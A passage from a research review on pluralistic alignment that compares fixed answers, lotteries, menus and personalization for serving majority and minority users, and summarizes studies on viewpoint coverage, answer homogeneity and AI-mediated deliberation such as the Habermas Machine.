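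The main comparison used Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and gave the untrained models explicit instructions to present several perspectives:

| Model | Coverage on Fu and colleagues' test | Score on OP-Bench, an outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Qwen3-8B, instructed | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instructed | 34.0 | 0.421 |

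Training greatly improved the small model on both tests. It beat GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, only on the test built from ValuePrism, which was also the source of its training data. Part of that lead probably came from learning which perspectives ValuePrism tends to include and how it words them. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that ValuePrism may favour the values of majority groups. If it does, a model could score high and still leave out a minority's view.

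The coverage score also gives every perspective equal credit, however many people hold it. This protects small groups better than matching percentages does, but the score measures only whether a view appears. For example, a text that explains why some families choose a religious eulogy is of little use to someone who wants one.

### Telling the model about the user

Other experiments let the answer depend on who is asking. In 2023, Siyan Zhao and colleagues proposed Group Preference Optimization, which adds a small module to a language model and trains the module to predict a new group's preferences from a few examples of that group's answers. Yao and colleagues point out that its experiments covered only multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than conversation.

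Group Preference Alignment, which Ishani Mondal and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from real conversations instead. It looks for differences in what user groups respond well to and records them as guidelines. The system then follows a group's guidelines through either prompt instructions or further training.

In several papers, a single model adapts to individual users. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) considers users who give a numerical weight to each of several objectives. To avoid a separate training run for each set of weights, it trains one model that takes the weights as an input. Using data about helpfulness and harmlessness, *Beyond Compromise* (2026) shows that the model's answers become more detailed as the weight on helpfulness rises. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the model instead receives a written description of the user, with instructions to use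 it only when relevant and not to infer preferences that the description doesn't support.

These methods need different information when someone sends a prompt:

| Method | What the system must know about the user |
|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Nothing |
| Ramesh and colleagues | The user's group |
| Group Preference Optimization | The user's group, and some of that group's answers |
| Group Preference Alignment | The user's group |
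| *Which Preferences to Train On?* | The weight the user gives to each objective |
| *Who Should We Listen to More?* | A description of the user's background |

Weights make it unnecessary to guess a person's group, but they cover only the objectives that the developer chose. For example, a user can't request a religious eulogy by changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Descriptions are more flexible, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* cites evidence that models told to adopt a group's viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

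Mistakes in identifying users' groups also change how often each group gets the answer it prefers. Suppose that in the 70/30 example the system identifies each user's group correctly 80% of the time and always acts on its guess. Then 80% of users get the answer they prefer, compared with 70% if the model always gives A. Minority users' chance of getting their preferred answer rises from zero to 80%, but majority users' chance falls from 100% to 80%. Below 70% accuracy, the system satisfies fewer people than always giving A. A menu that let users choose between A and B would avoid these errors.

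### Training for a whole menu

Training a model to offer a menu of answers would reward each answer for what it adds to the others. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* trains a model against several opponents, but its experiments score one answer at a time.

They start from Gemma-2-9B-it, a nine-billion-parameter Google model, and train it for three rounds. A reward model supplies the preferences, so no people take part. GPT-5-mini then judges the results on standard tests of how well models follow instructions:

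| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| INPO, the best earlier game-based method tested | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* | 57.3% | 52.3% |

The gains over INPO are modest, and a single judge's average can't show whether different groups benefited. A second version uses three reward models to represent people with different standards and trains a separate policy for each. The policies' AlpacaEval win rates range from 56.0% to 59.6%. All three reward models score the general quality of answers, so their scores may differ much less than the preferences of users who want opposite things.

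None of these experiments tests Cai and Zheng's k/(k+1) guarantee for menus. Testing it for a menu of three would require checking whether the menu's win rate stays above 75% against single answers from models trained specifically to beat that menu. Beating an ordinary model would prove little, because three answers sampled from any model reach a 75% win rate against a fourth from the same model if ties count as wins.

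The closest experimental evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers often let a model try a problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt is correct. Cai and Zheng cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which models given many attempts did worse on this measure after reinforcement learning than before it. Chen and colleagues found, also in 2025, that a standard way of training on worked solutions can be poorly suited to repeated attempts too, and proposed a different training loss. Training for one good answer can therefore make a set of answers worse. But a correct solution is correct for everyone, so these experiments don't show whether a varied set of answers would satisfy people who want different things.

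### What simulated groups can show

Simulated groups let researchers control the conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues could change the ratio between groups from 1:1 to 10:1 while keeping everyone's preferences the same, which would be hard with real people. They also knew each user's true group, so they could check the clustering. If a method fails under these conditions, it will probably fail with real users too.

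Success with simulated users is less informative, because they choose more consistently than real people do. Suppose each comparison pairs an answer typical of one group's taste with an answer typical of the other's, and we assign people to the group whose answers they choose more often. Five comparisons place 99% of people correctly if they follow their group's taste 90% of the time, but only 68% if they follow it 60% of the time. In the second case, even 25 comparisons place only 85% correctly. Real people may also fit no group, or agree with one group about answer length and another about politics.

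The MaxMin-RLHF experiments used GPT-4 both to supply the training preferences and to score the results. If GPT-4 is wrong about what a PhD student wants, the policy learns the same error and scores well for it. A high win rate therefore shows that the policy learned GPT-4's version of the group's preferences, which may differ from what the group's members would choose.

Survey data avoid part of this problem because the percentages come from real people. But GlobalOpinionQA records which option people chose, and the respondents never read the answers that Pythia-2.8B or Gemma-2B produced. Someone who thinks the European Union has handled climate change badly might still prefer a balanced answer to one that agrees with them. Researchers would have to show people the answers to learn which ones they prefer.

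## Tests of how varied existing models' answers are

A menu of sampled answers can help the 30% only if it includes B. Developers mostly train models to give one good answer at a time, so sampling more answers may not add much variety. Several teams have measured how varied the answers of released models are.

### Why training narrows the answers

When the KL penalty is weak, RLHF turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. Suppose users split 51/49 between A and B, and the starting model gives both equally often. The trained model then gives A 60% of the time when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, and 98% when it is 0.01. This is an example of preference collapse. Halpern and colleagues warn that the same step can magnify seemingly minor errors in the reward model.

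In an early measurement reported in 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that a model's answers were less varied after RLHF than after training to imitate example answers, although the RLHF model performed better on unfamiliar prompts.

Annotators' tastes may add to the problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar-sounding text. They model the reward as an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

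π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β).

If the starting model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, the first rises to 92% when α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. This bias favours whichever answer is more typical of ordinary text, so it can work against a majority as well as a minority.

To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct. Annotators rated the more typical answer as more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model measured typicality. Typical answers may also be easier to read, which would make some of this preference reasonable. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the estimate can't be used in the formula directly.

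### How much a model repeats itself

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, drawing 50 answers from each model to each request. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then used these lists to score how similar any two answers were. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, so switching to another company's model may not add much variety.

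Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a weak comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In the original data, 20% to 32% of same-request pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. The repetition is therefore real, but a high similarity score is poor evidence that two answers make the same point.

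Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly, by asking 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write a metaphor about time 50 times each. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, as did 85% of the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor. At the 85% rate, five independent answers would include a metaphor other than a river at most 55% of the time on average. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so this is close to a worst case. But across all 12, the average similarity between answers from the same model was still 0.805, and this gives no sign that newer models repeat themselves less.

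Neither team knows how varied people's own answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Repetition matters more on questions that divide users, such as political ones, than in a river metaphor, which probably disappoints few people. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), five chatbots scored presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. On average, 94% of an action's 300 scores were within one point of their median, so a user who disliked a score would usually have gained little by asking again or trying another of the five chatbots. Among the exceptions was expanded parole and asylum admissions, for which 54% of the scores were positive and 29% negative.

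### Whose values the answers express

Measuring variety alone doesn't show whose answers are missing, so *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The study used everyday prompts and two scales from research on global values. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasizing self-expression. For each prompt, people chose among a response from each end of a scale, a balanced response and a standard answer from Llama 3.3.

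People's average choices centred on the balanced responses, but in every country many people leaned toward each combination of values. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each scale. Chance explains part of the spread among people, since each person's score on a scale rests on only about seven prompts, but it can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way. They leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

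The same study tested menus of four independent draws. On average, only 15% of menus contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, which makes word choices more random, didn't reliably help. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

*POW* (2025) used writing tasks to reveal models' political positions indirectly, and found that models seldom expressed extreme authoritarian or economically right-wing liberal positions.

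Missing answers also distort the data for the next round of training. If a model hardly ever writes a religious reply to someone who is grieving, annotators who would prefer one can't show it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that four standard methods struggled to learn traditional or survival-oriented preferences from ordinary samples, even when the samples came from 21 models. All four did better with deliberately contrasting answers from a single model. The team used such answers to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

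### One balanced answer

A model's answers can become more alike while each one covers more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) labels answers to yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". A model that used to answer "yes" half the time and "no" half the time might learn to present both sides every time.

Developers' published rules mostly call for this kind of answer. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should describe significant views fairly and give weight to the evidence for each. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information and use neutral wording on contested questions. It should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but should be willing to make the strongest case for a view on request. It should also avoid false balance where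 the evidence is clear. Companies run their own neutrality tests, but *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes the tests as proprietary and their methods as opaque.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans how well eight models' answers to contested questions represented their views. Each person took three of 60 questions, wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a viewpoint as covered by a model's answer if the people who held it rated that answer at least 4 on average.

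| Answers | Share of viewpoints covered | Share of people whose viewpoint is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 39% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3, the best model | 42% | 53% |
| Hypothetical answer covering only the largest viewpoint | 17% | 52% |
| Best of all eight models' answers for each viewpoint | 69% | 77% |

The average model covered more viewpoints than a one-sided answer would, but fewer people. An answer that mentions every side can leave people on all sides feeling poorly represented. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. Seven of the eight models covered none of them, and o4-mini covered two, which accounted for 66% of participants.

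The last row of the table shows whether each group could find at least one of eight answers that represented it, which is the closest these tests come to a menu. The improvement is large, but chance inflates it. About 60 people answered each question and formed between seven and eight viewpoints on average, so many groups were tiny. When a small group rates eight answers, its average is likely to reach 4 for one of them by luck.

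Models that covered more viewpoints also tended to seem more politically slanted in an earlier study by other researchers. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, but it is based on seven models. With that few, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the two were unrelated.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and testing newer ones without new participants requires a language model to predict people's ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from using the average of a person's ratings of the other seven answers as the prediction. The automated test therefore adds little information about individuals, though it ranked the eight models much as people did.

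*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief during a conversation. The user may like the answers better but is less likely to see opposing views.

### Asking for variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, prompts a model for several answers at once, each with a probability. On poems, stories and jokes, it made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and the increase was larger for more capable models. When asked repeatedly to name a US state, models kept choosing a few, such as California and Texas. With the new prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of text. But how often an answer appears in text is a poor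 guide to how many users want it. If 30% of users prefer an answer that writers seldom produce, a model that matched the text would still seldom give it.

Stating the probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers at once. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87% when it also had to state probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% with the plain request and 94% with probabilities. Much of the benefit seems to come from writing the answers together, because the model can then avoid repeating itself.

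Some prompts mainly change the wording of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five ways of asking for more original metaphors, still drawing each answer separately. The most effective prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of the answers' spread rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas, which discounts rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be chance. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, which makes the drop harder to interpret.

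Zhang, Milli and colleagues provide better evidence that a prompt can widen viewpoints. They asked one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values", without naming any values:

| Menu of four contains | Independent draws | Four answers written together |
|---|---|---|
| A traditional answer | 15% | 60% |
| A survival-oriented answer | 30% | 53% |

Menus of independently drawn answers would need at least 23 answers to include a traditional one 60% of the time. This is a practical example of the theoretical advantage of composing a menu as a whole. Unlike ordinary sampling, the prompt both asks for different values and has the model write all the answers together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Even with this prompt, two menus in five lacked a traditional answer.

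Prompting can also increase the range of views in a single response. When Fu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to present several perspectives, its coverage of the reference views rose from 16.6 to 27.2 out of 100.

Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should also preserve variety in training, so that users don't have to choose special settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a provider can add a prompt automatically. But they didn't test whether their own prompts made the answers worse, and more variety doesn't help users if the extra answers are bad.

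### Whether a varied menu serves anyone

A menu can serve a group only if the group's preferred answer appears on it, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that even many different answers may miss the positions people hold. The menu must also express those positions well. Suppose that in the 70/30 example a menu contains some version of B 60% of the time, but half of those versions are too clumsy or stereotyped to satisfy the people who want B. Those people then get an answer they want 30% of the time, the same as if the model gave one answer at random in proportion to support.

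None of these studies measured that rate. The test of menus of four used GPT-4o to decide whether an answer was traditional, and didn't ask traditional readers to choose from the menu. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked members of each group whether an answer represented their perspective, but someone can feel well represented by an answer and still find it useless for their task.

Automated judges are a weak substitute for those readers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from reward models and language models. The scores tracked the average human rating less well when people disagreed about an answer. A program that chose from the menu for a user could have the same weakness, which would make it least reliable on the prompts where groups want different things.

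## Studies of what people want and accept

A menu or a compromise helps a minority only if its members accept what they get. Researchers have studied whether they do by asking people to rate model answers, judge short lists of statements, and help write shared statements.

### How much people disagree about answers

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Most participants held two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values, and two about a subject that people around them disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

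In a US sample that roughly matched the census, the most popular model came first 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Random choice would give 25%, so people did share a favourite, but they preferred another model more than half the time. Some of those choices were due to luck, because each model gave only one answer and a good model sometimes writes a poor one. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so they rarely judged the same text.

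People disagreed more about how important it was for a model to reflect their values than about the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. Before the conversations, they scored the importance of each from 0 to 100. Accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

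Giving each demographic group its own answer helps less when such disagreements run mostly within groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group prefer answer A, while everyone else prefers B. Group membership explains only 4% of the variation in preferences. A model that gave each group its majority's answer would satisfy 60% of users, compared with 50% if it gave everyone A. Neither group as a whole would lose much under a shared answer, but half of all users would still get the answer they didn't prefer.

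The evidence suggests that much disagreement is of this kind. The Community Alignment study, for example, found people leaning toward each combination of values in every country it covered. In PRISM, people who sent nearly the same prompt still gave different ratings. Seven religious and seven non-religious people, for instance, asked whether God exists, but that is too few to show how much of the difference in ratings religion explained.

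Demographics make some difference. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. When only men chose, the model they chose tended to serve other people less well. When only white Americans chose, the result seemed better for the population as a whole than when a representative 100 chose, but worse for non-white people. Model rankings also varied by region. For example, one small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. But random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings, so part of the regional variation may be due to chance.

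These comparisons show that demographics matter, but they don't show how much of the total disagreement demographics explain. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and check whom a model serves, without assuming that everyone in a group shares a view. Dividing people into smaller groups doesn't solve the problem, because each estimate is then based on fewer people.

### Whether a few statements can represent most people

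*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing k statements to represent n people, with each statement assigned to an equal share of n/k people. A set of statements fails the paper's standard, balanced justified representation, if some group of at least n/k people would all rate another statement at or above a certain level, but all rate the statements assigned to them below that level.

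The method builds the set one statement at a time:

1. Among the people who don't yet have a statement, find the statement whose (n/k)-th highest rating is as high as possible.
2. Assign it to the n/k people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat until there are k statements.

To see why this works, suppose n/k people all rate some statement s at 4 or more, but all rate their assigned statements below 4. Just before the first of them was assigned a statement, all n/k were still available, so the method could have chosen s. It must therefore have chosen a statement that did at least as well, and assigned it only to people who rated it at least 4. The first member of the group was one of those people, which contradicts the assumption.

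The proof assumes that a language model can find the best statement and predict everyone's ratings perfectly. Even then, the guarantee protects only groups that are large enough for the number of places available. In the 70/30 example, it requires B only when there are at least four places, because 30% is less than a third but more than a quarter. With ten places, it would give about seven to supporters of A and three to supporters of B. That split suits a summary of public opinion, but someone choosing one answer from a menu needs only one good version of B.

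In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 Americans about abortion and used GPT-4o to produce five statements from their responses. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 Americans then rated how well each statement captured their view, from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). They also rated five statements that GPT-4o had written in response to a single direct request. For each set, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating:

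| Result for 100 new participants | Fish and colleagues' method | Direct request to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Rated it "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| Rated it "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Rated it below "well", the midpoint | 1 | 3 |
| Most people who preferred any one statement from the other set | 6 | 12 |

Five statements represented most of these people well, and the direct request did nearly as well as the more elaborate method. If participants had picked their own favourite from each set, the averages would have been at least as high, because the researchers had to assign exactly 20 people to each statement. The last row resembles the test for a fixed menu, which measures how many people prefer the same outside answer. The theorem for five answers allows up to 46.5%, but the only outside answers here were the five statements in the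 other set.

In an earlier pilot about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 new participants said that one of five statements captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly". However, both topics have a few familiar positions, and agreeing with a statement is different from finding an answer useful.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), the successor to that work, found that using exactly five statements did less well than letting the number vary. Its method, PROSE, limits only the total number of words. The paper tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. With about 160 words in total, PROSE averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6. A version with exactly five statements averaged between 2.8 and 3.2, although its lists were two to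 three times as long, and it typically left some people with a statement that suited them very badly. On the reviews of an obesity drug, the difference between the two versions could have been due to chance.

GPT-4o supplied the ratings, so no reviewer or resident saw these lists. The results give reason to doubt that five statements are always enough, but they don't show how many people would have felt left out.

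PRISM provides some evidence that offering people several answers from one model gives them less to choose between than offering answers from different models. After the opening message, participants rated two answers at each turn, both from the model they had liked best. These answers were more alike than answers from different models, and their ratings were closer together.

### Whether one text can satisfy opposed groups

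If both sides accepted the same text, a menu would be unnecessary. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* tested whether they would, with 7,434 Americans and questions from Reddit about 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each. Some of the answers were the normal responses of five models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. GPT-5.4 wrote the others, which argued for one side, argued for the other, or gave each side a short paragraph.

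On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The scale runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means that a person agrees with the statement "I approve of this AI response". A score of 0.60 therefore means mild approval, not that 60% of people approved. The two sides' approval of balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Balanced answers scored less than 10% lower than answers that took the participant's own side.

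On political questions, then, one answer can be acceptable to both sides with a modest sacrifice. But the study's participants didn't choose between balanced and one-sided answers, and they hadn't asked the questions themselves. Approval was also lower for politically charged questions, where users are most likely to want support for one side.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a statement on behalf of a group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question:

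1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts, and the members vote on these.
4. Members write criticisms of the winning statement, the system revises it, and they vote again.

In 75 groups, members compared the machine's statement with one by a human mediator, a participant who had received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison left out the criticism stage. In three other sets of groups that included that stage, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time.

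The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of members on each side of a question, so a 70/30 split scores 40 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to moving from 70/30 to 74/26. In one set, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views doesn't explain the gain.

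Part of the gain came from people changing their minds. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30% of rounds and not moving in 60%. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. A developer who wants to serve a minority without changing its views can't simply count this as success, because members of a minority can stop losing by adopting the majority's view. Still, in two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did.

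The statements also reflected the minority's opinions. When a group disagreed, the minority made up 29% of it on average, almost the same as in the 70/30 example. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides. The minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. However, a statement can lie closer to the minority's side and still fail to satisfy the minority.

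Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a developer could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence. The machine can use the Schulze method, which picks the statement that would beat every other statement in a head-to-head vote, if there is one (a Condorcet winner). Under this rule, a 70% majority that preferred its own side's statement could always outvote a compromise. The revised statements still moved toward the minority, which suggests that many majority members accepted concessions.

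Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found no tendency for vaguer statements to attract broader support in two large public discussions. The researchers had expected one, in line with the common suspicion that compromises succeed because they are vague. They measured vagueness by how much readers would disagree about what a statement permits in particular cases, using language models to play the readers. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This was a correlation across existing statements, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone made a particular compromise vaguer.

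Critics of the Habermas Machine mostly object to its purpose. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement, even if they don't agree with all of it. If so, a high rating doesn't mean that they have resolved the conflict.

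In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who reflected the UK population, opinions on Brexit didn't change, though opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for making asylum easier, for instance, rose from 39% to 51%. Some people may also refuse to take part, and a compromise among the rest could miss their views. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

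### Whether people accept chance and compromise as fair

The philosophical case for lotteries depends partly on whether losing a fair draw is easier to accept than being passed over. In *Fair Procedures* (2005), the economists Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels tested this with bargaining games in which a lottery could decide who got the larger payment. People were willing to accept an unbiased lottery in place of an equal split, but resisted biased ones.

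It isn't obvious how this applies to the 70/30 example. A lottery that gives A with probability 0.7 treats every user's vote equally, but a user who prefers B may consider it biased because the odds favour the other side. The players in a bargaining game also know that a lottery took place, whereas a chatbot's user normally doesn't.

Moore, Choi and Levine asked in *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) which compromises people consider best when groups value different things. They compared the utilitarian rule, which adds everyone's utilities, with the Nash product, which multiplies them. Participants strongly preferred the proposals with the highest Nash product.

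Suppose that A and B are each worth 1 to the users who prefer them and 0 to the rest, and a compromise, C, is worth 0.6 to everyone. If 70% of users prefer A, adding utilities favours A, with an average of 0.7. Multiplying them favours C, because A and B are each worth 0 to somebody, which makes their products 0. If there is no compromise and the model answers at random, applying the same rule to users' chances of getting the answer they prefer leads to the proportional lottery. But people who like the rule's compromises might not like its lotteries, so the experiment supports choosing C more directly than it supports answering at random.

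### Whether people choose well from a menu

A menu of answers helps only if the user reads it. Reading five 300-word answers takes about six minutes at a typical speed, which may be worthwhile for a eulogy but not for a recipe. PRISM's participants compared four answers at a time, but Kirk and colleagues had told the models to write no more than 50 words, partly to prevent fatigue. Fish and colleagues' participants rated ten short statements. Both teams paid participants to read everything, so their studies are little help in predicting how many answers an ordinary user would read.

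Too many options can also discourage people from choosing. In an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, a shop offered customers either 6 or 24 jams to taste. About 30% of those who stopped at the small display later bought a jar, compared with 3% at the large one. Later experiments often failed to find this effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero. A menu of three or five answers has fewer options than the small display, though long texts are harder to compare than jams.

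A program could choose for the user if it can predict what the user wants. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on this by hiding one of each participant's five ratings and asking the model to predict it. For pairs of statements that the same person had rated differently, the predictions put them in the right order 87.4% of the time. Most mistakes involved statements with similar ratings, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference to the user.

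In the 70/30 example, if the menu always contained both A and B, a program this accurate for both groups would give 87% of users the answer they prefer, compared with 70% if the model always gave A. With two independent draws at the equilibrium described earlier, the figure would be only 72%, because many menus would contain the same answer twice.

But GPT-4o had a lot of information about these people. Each had written about abortion, typically for 26 minutes, and rated four other statements about it. Models with less information do worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro was barely more accurate than a simple average at predicting how well an answer represented someone. Boehmer and colleagues used GPT-4o in two ways to predict the same people's ratings from their reviews or comments. The two sets of predictions had a relatively low correlation, so at least one must have been a poor predictor of what those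 people wanted.

Predictions can still be useful for groups. When Tessler, Bakker and colleagues removed different parts of the Habermas Machine, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the high ratings of its statements. The group members then voted on the results and could correct mistakes, which users can't do when a program silently picks one answer from a menu.

### A direct comparison

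None of these studies offered opposed groups a fixed answer, a random answer and a menu from the same model. Fish and colleagues came closest to testing a menu, but matched people with statements instead of letting them choose. The lottery experiments used money, and the Habermas Machine produced one text for everyone.

To test this directly, researchers would first find prompts on which people firmly prefer different answers, and record who prefers which. They would then randomly assign people to receive the majority's answer, one drawn at random, or a menu of answers, and ask how satisfied they were with the result. The researchers should tell some of the people given a randomly drawn answer that it was chosen by chance, since knowing this might change whether they consider the result fair. They should also record how long people spend reading the menu and whether they find the answer they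 preferred earlier.

The experiment would have to measure results separately for each group, so it would need more participants. Reliably detecting a rise in the minority's satisfaction from 50% to 60% takes about 390 minority users for each way of answering. If the minority makes up 30% of participants, comparing all three ways of answering requires about 3,900 people, roughly half as many as took part in the study of political neutrality.
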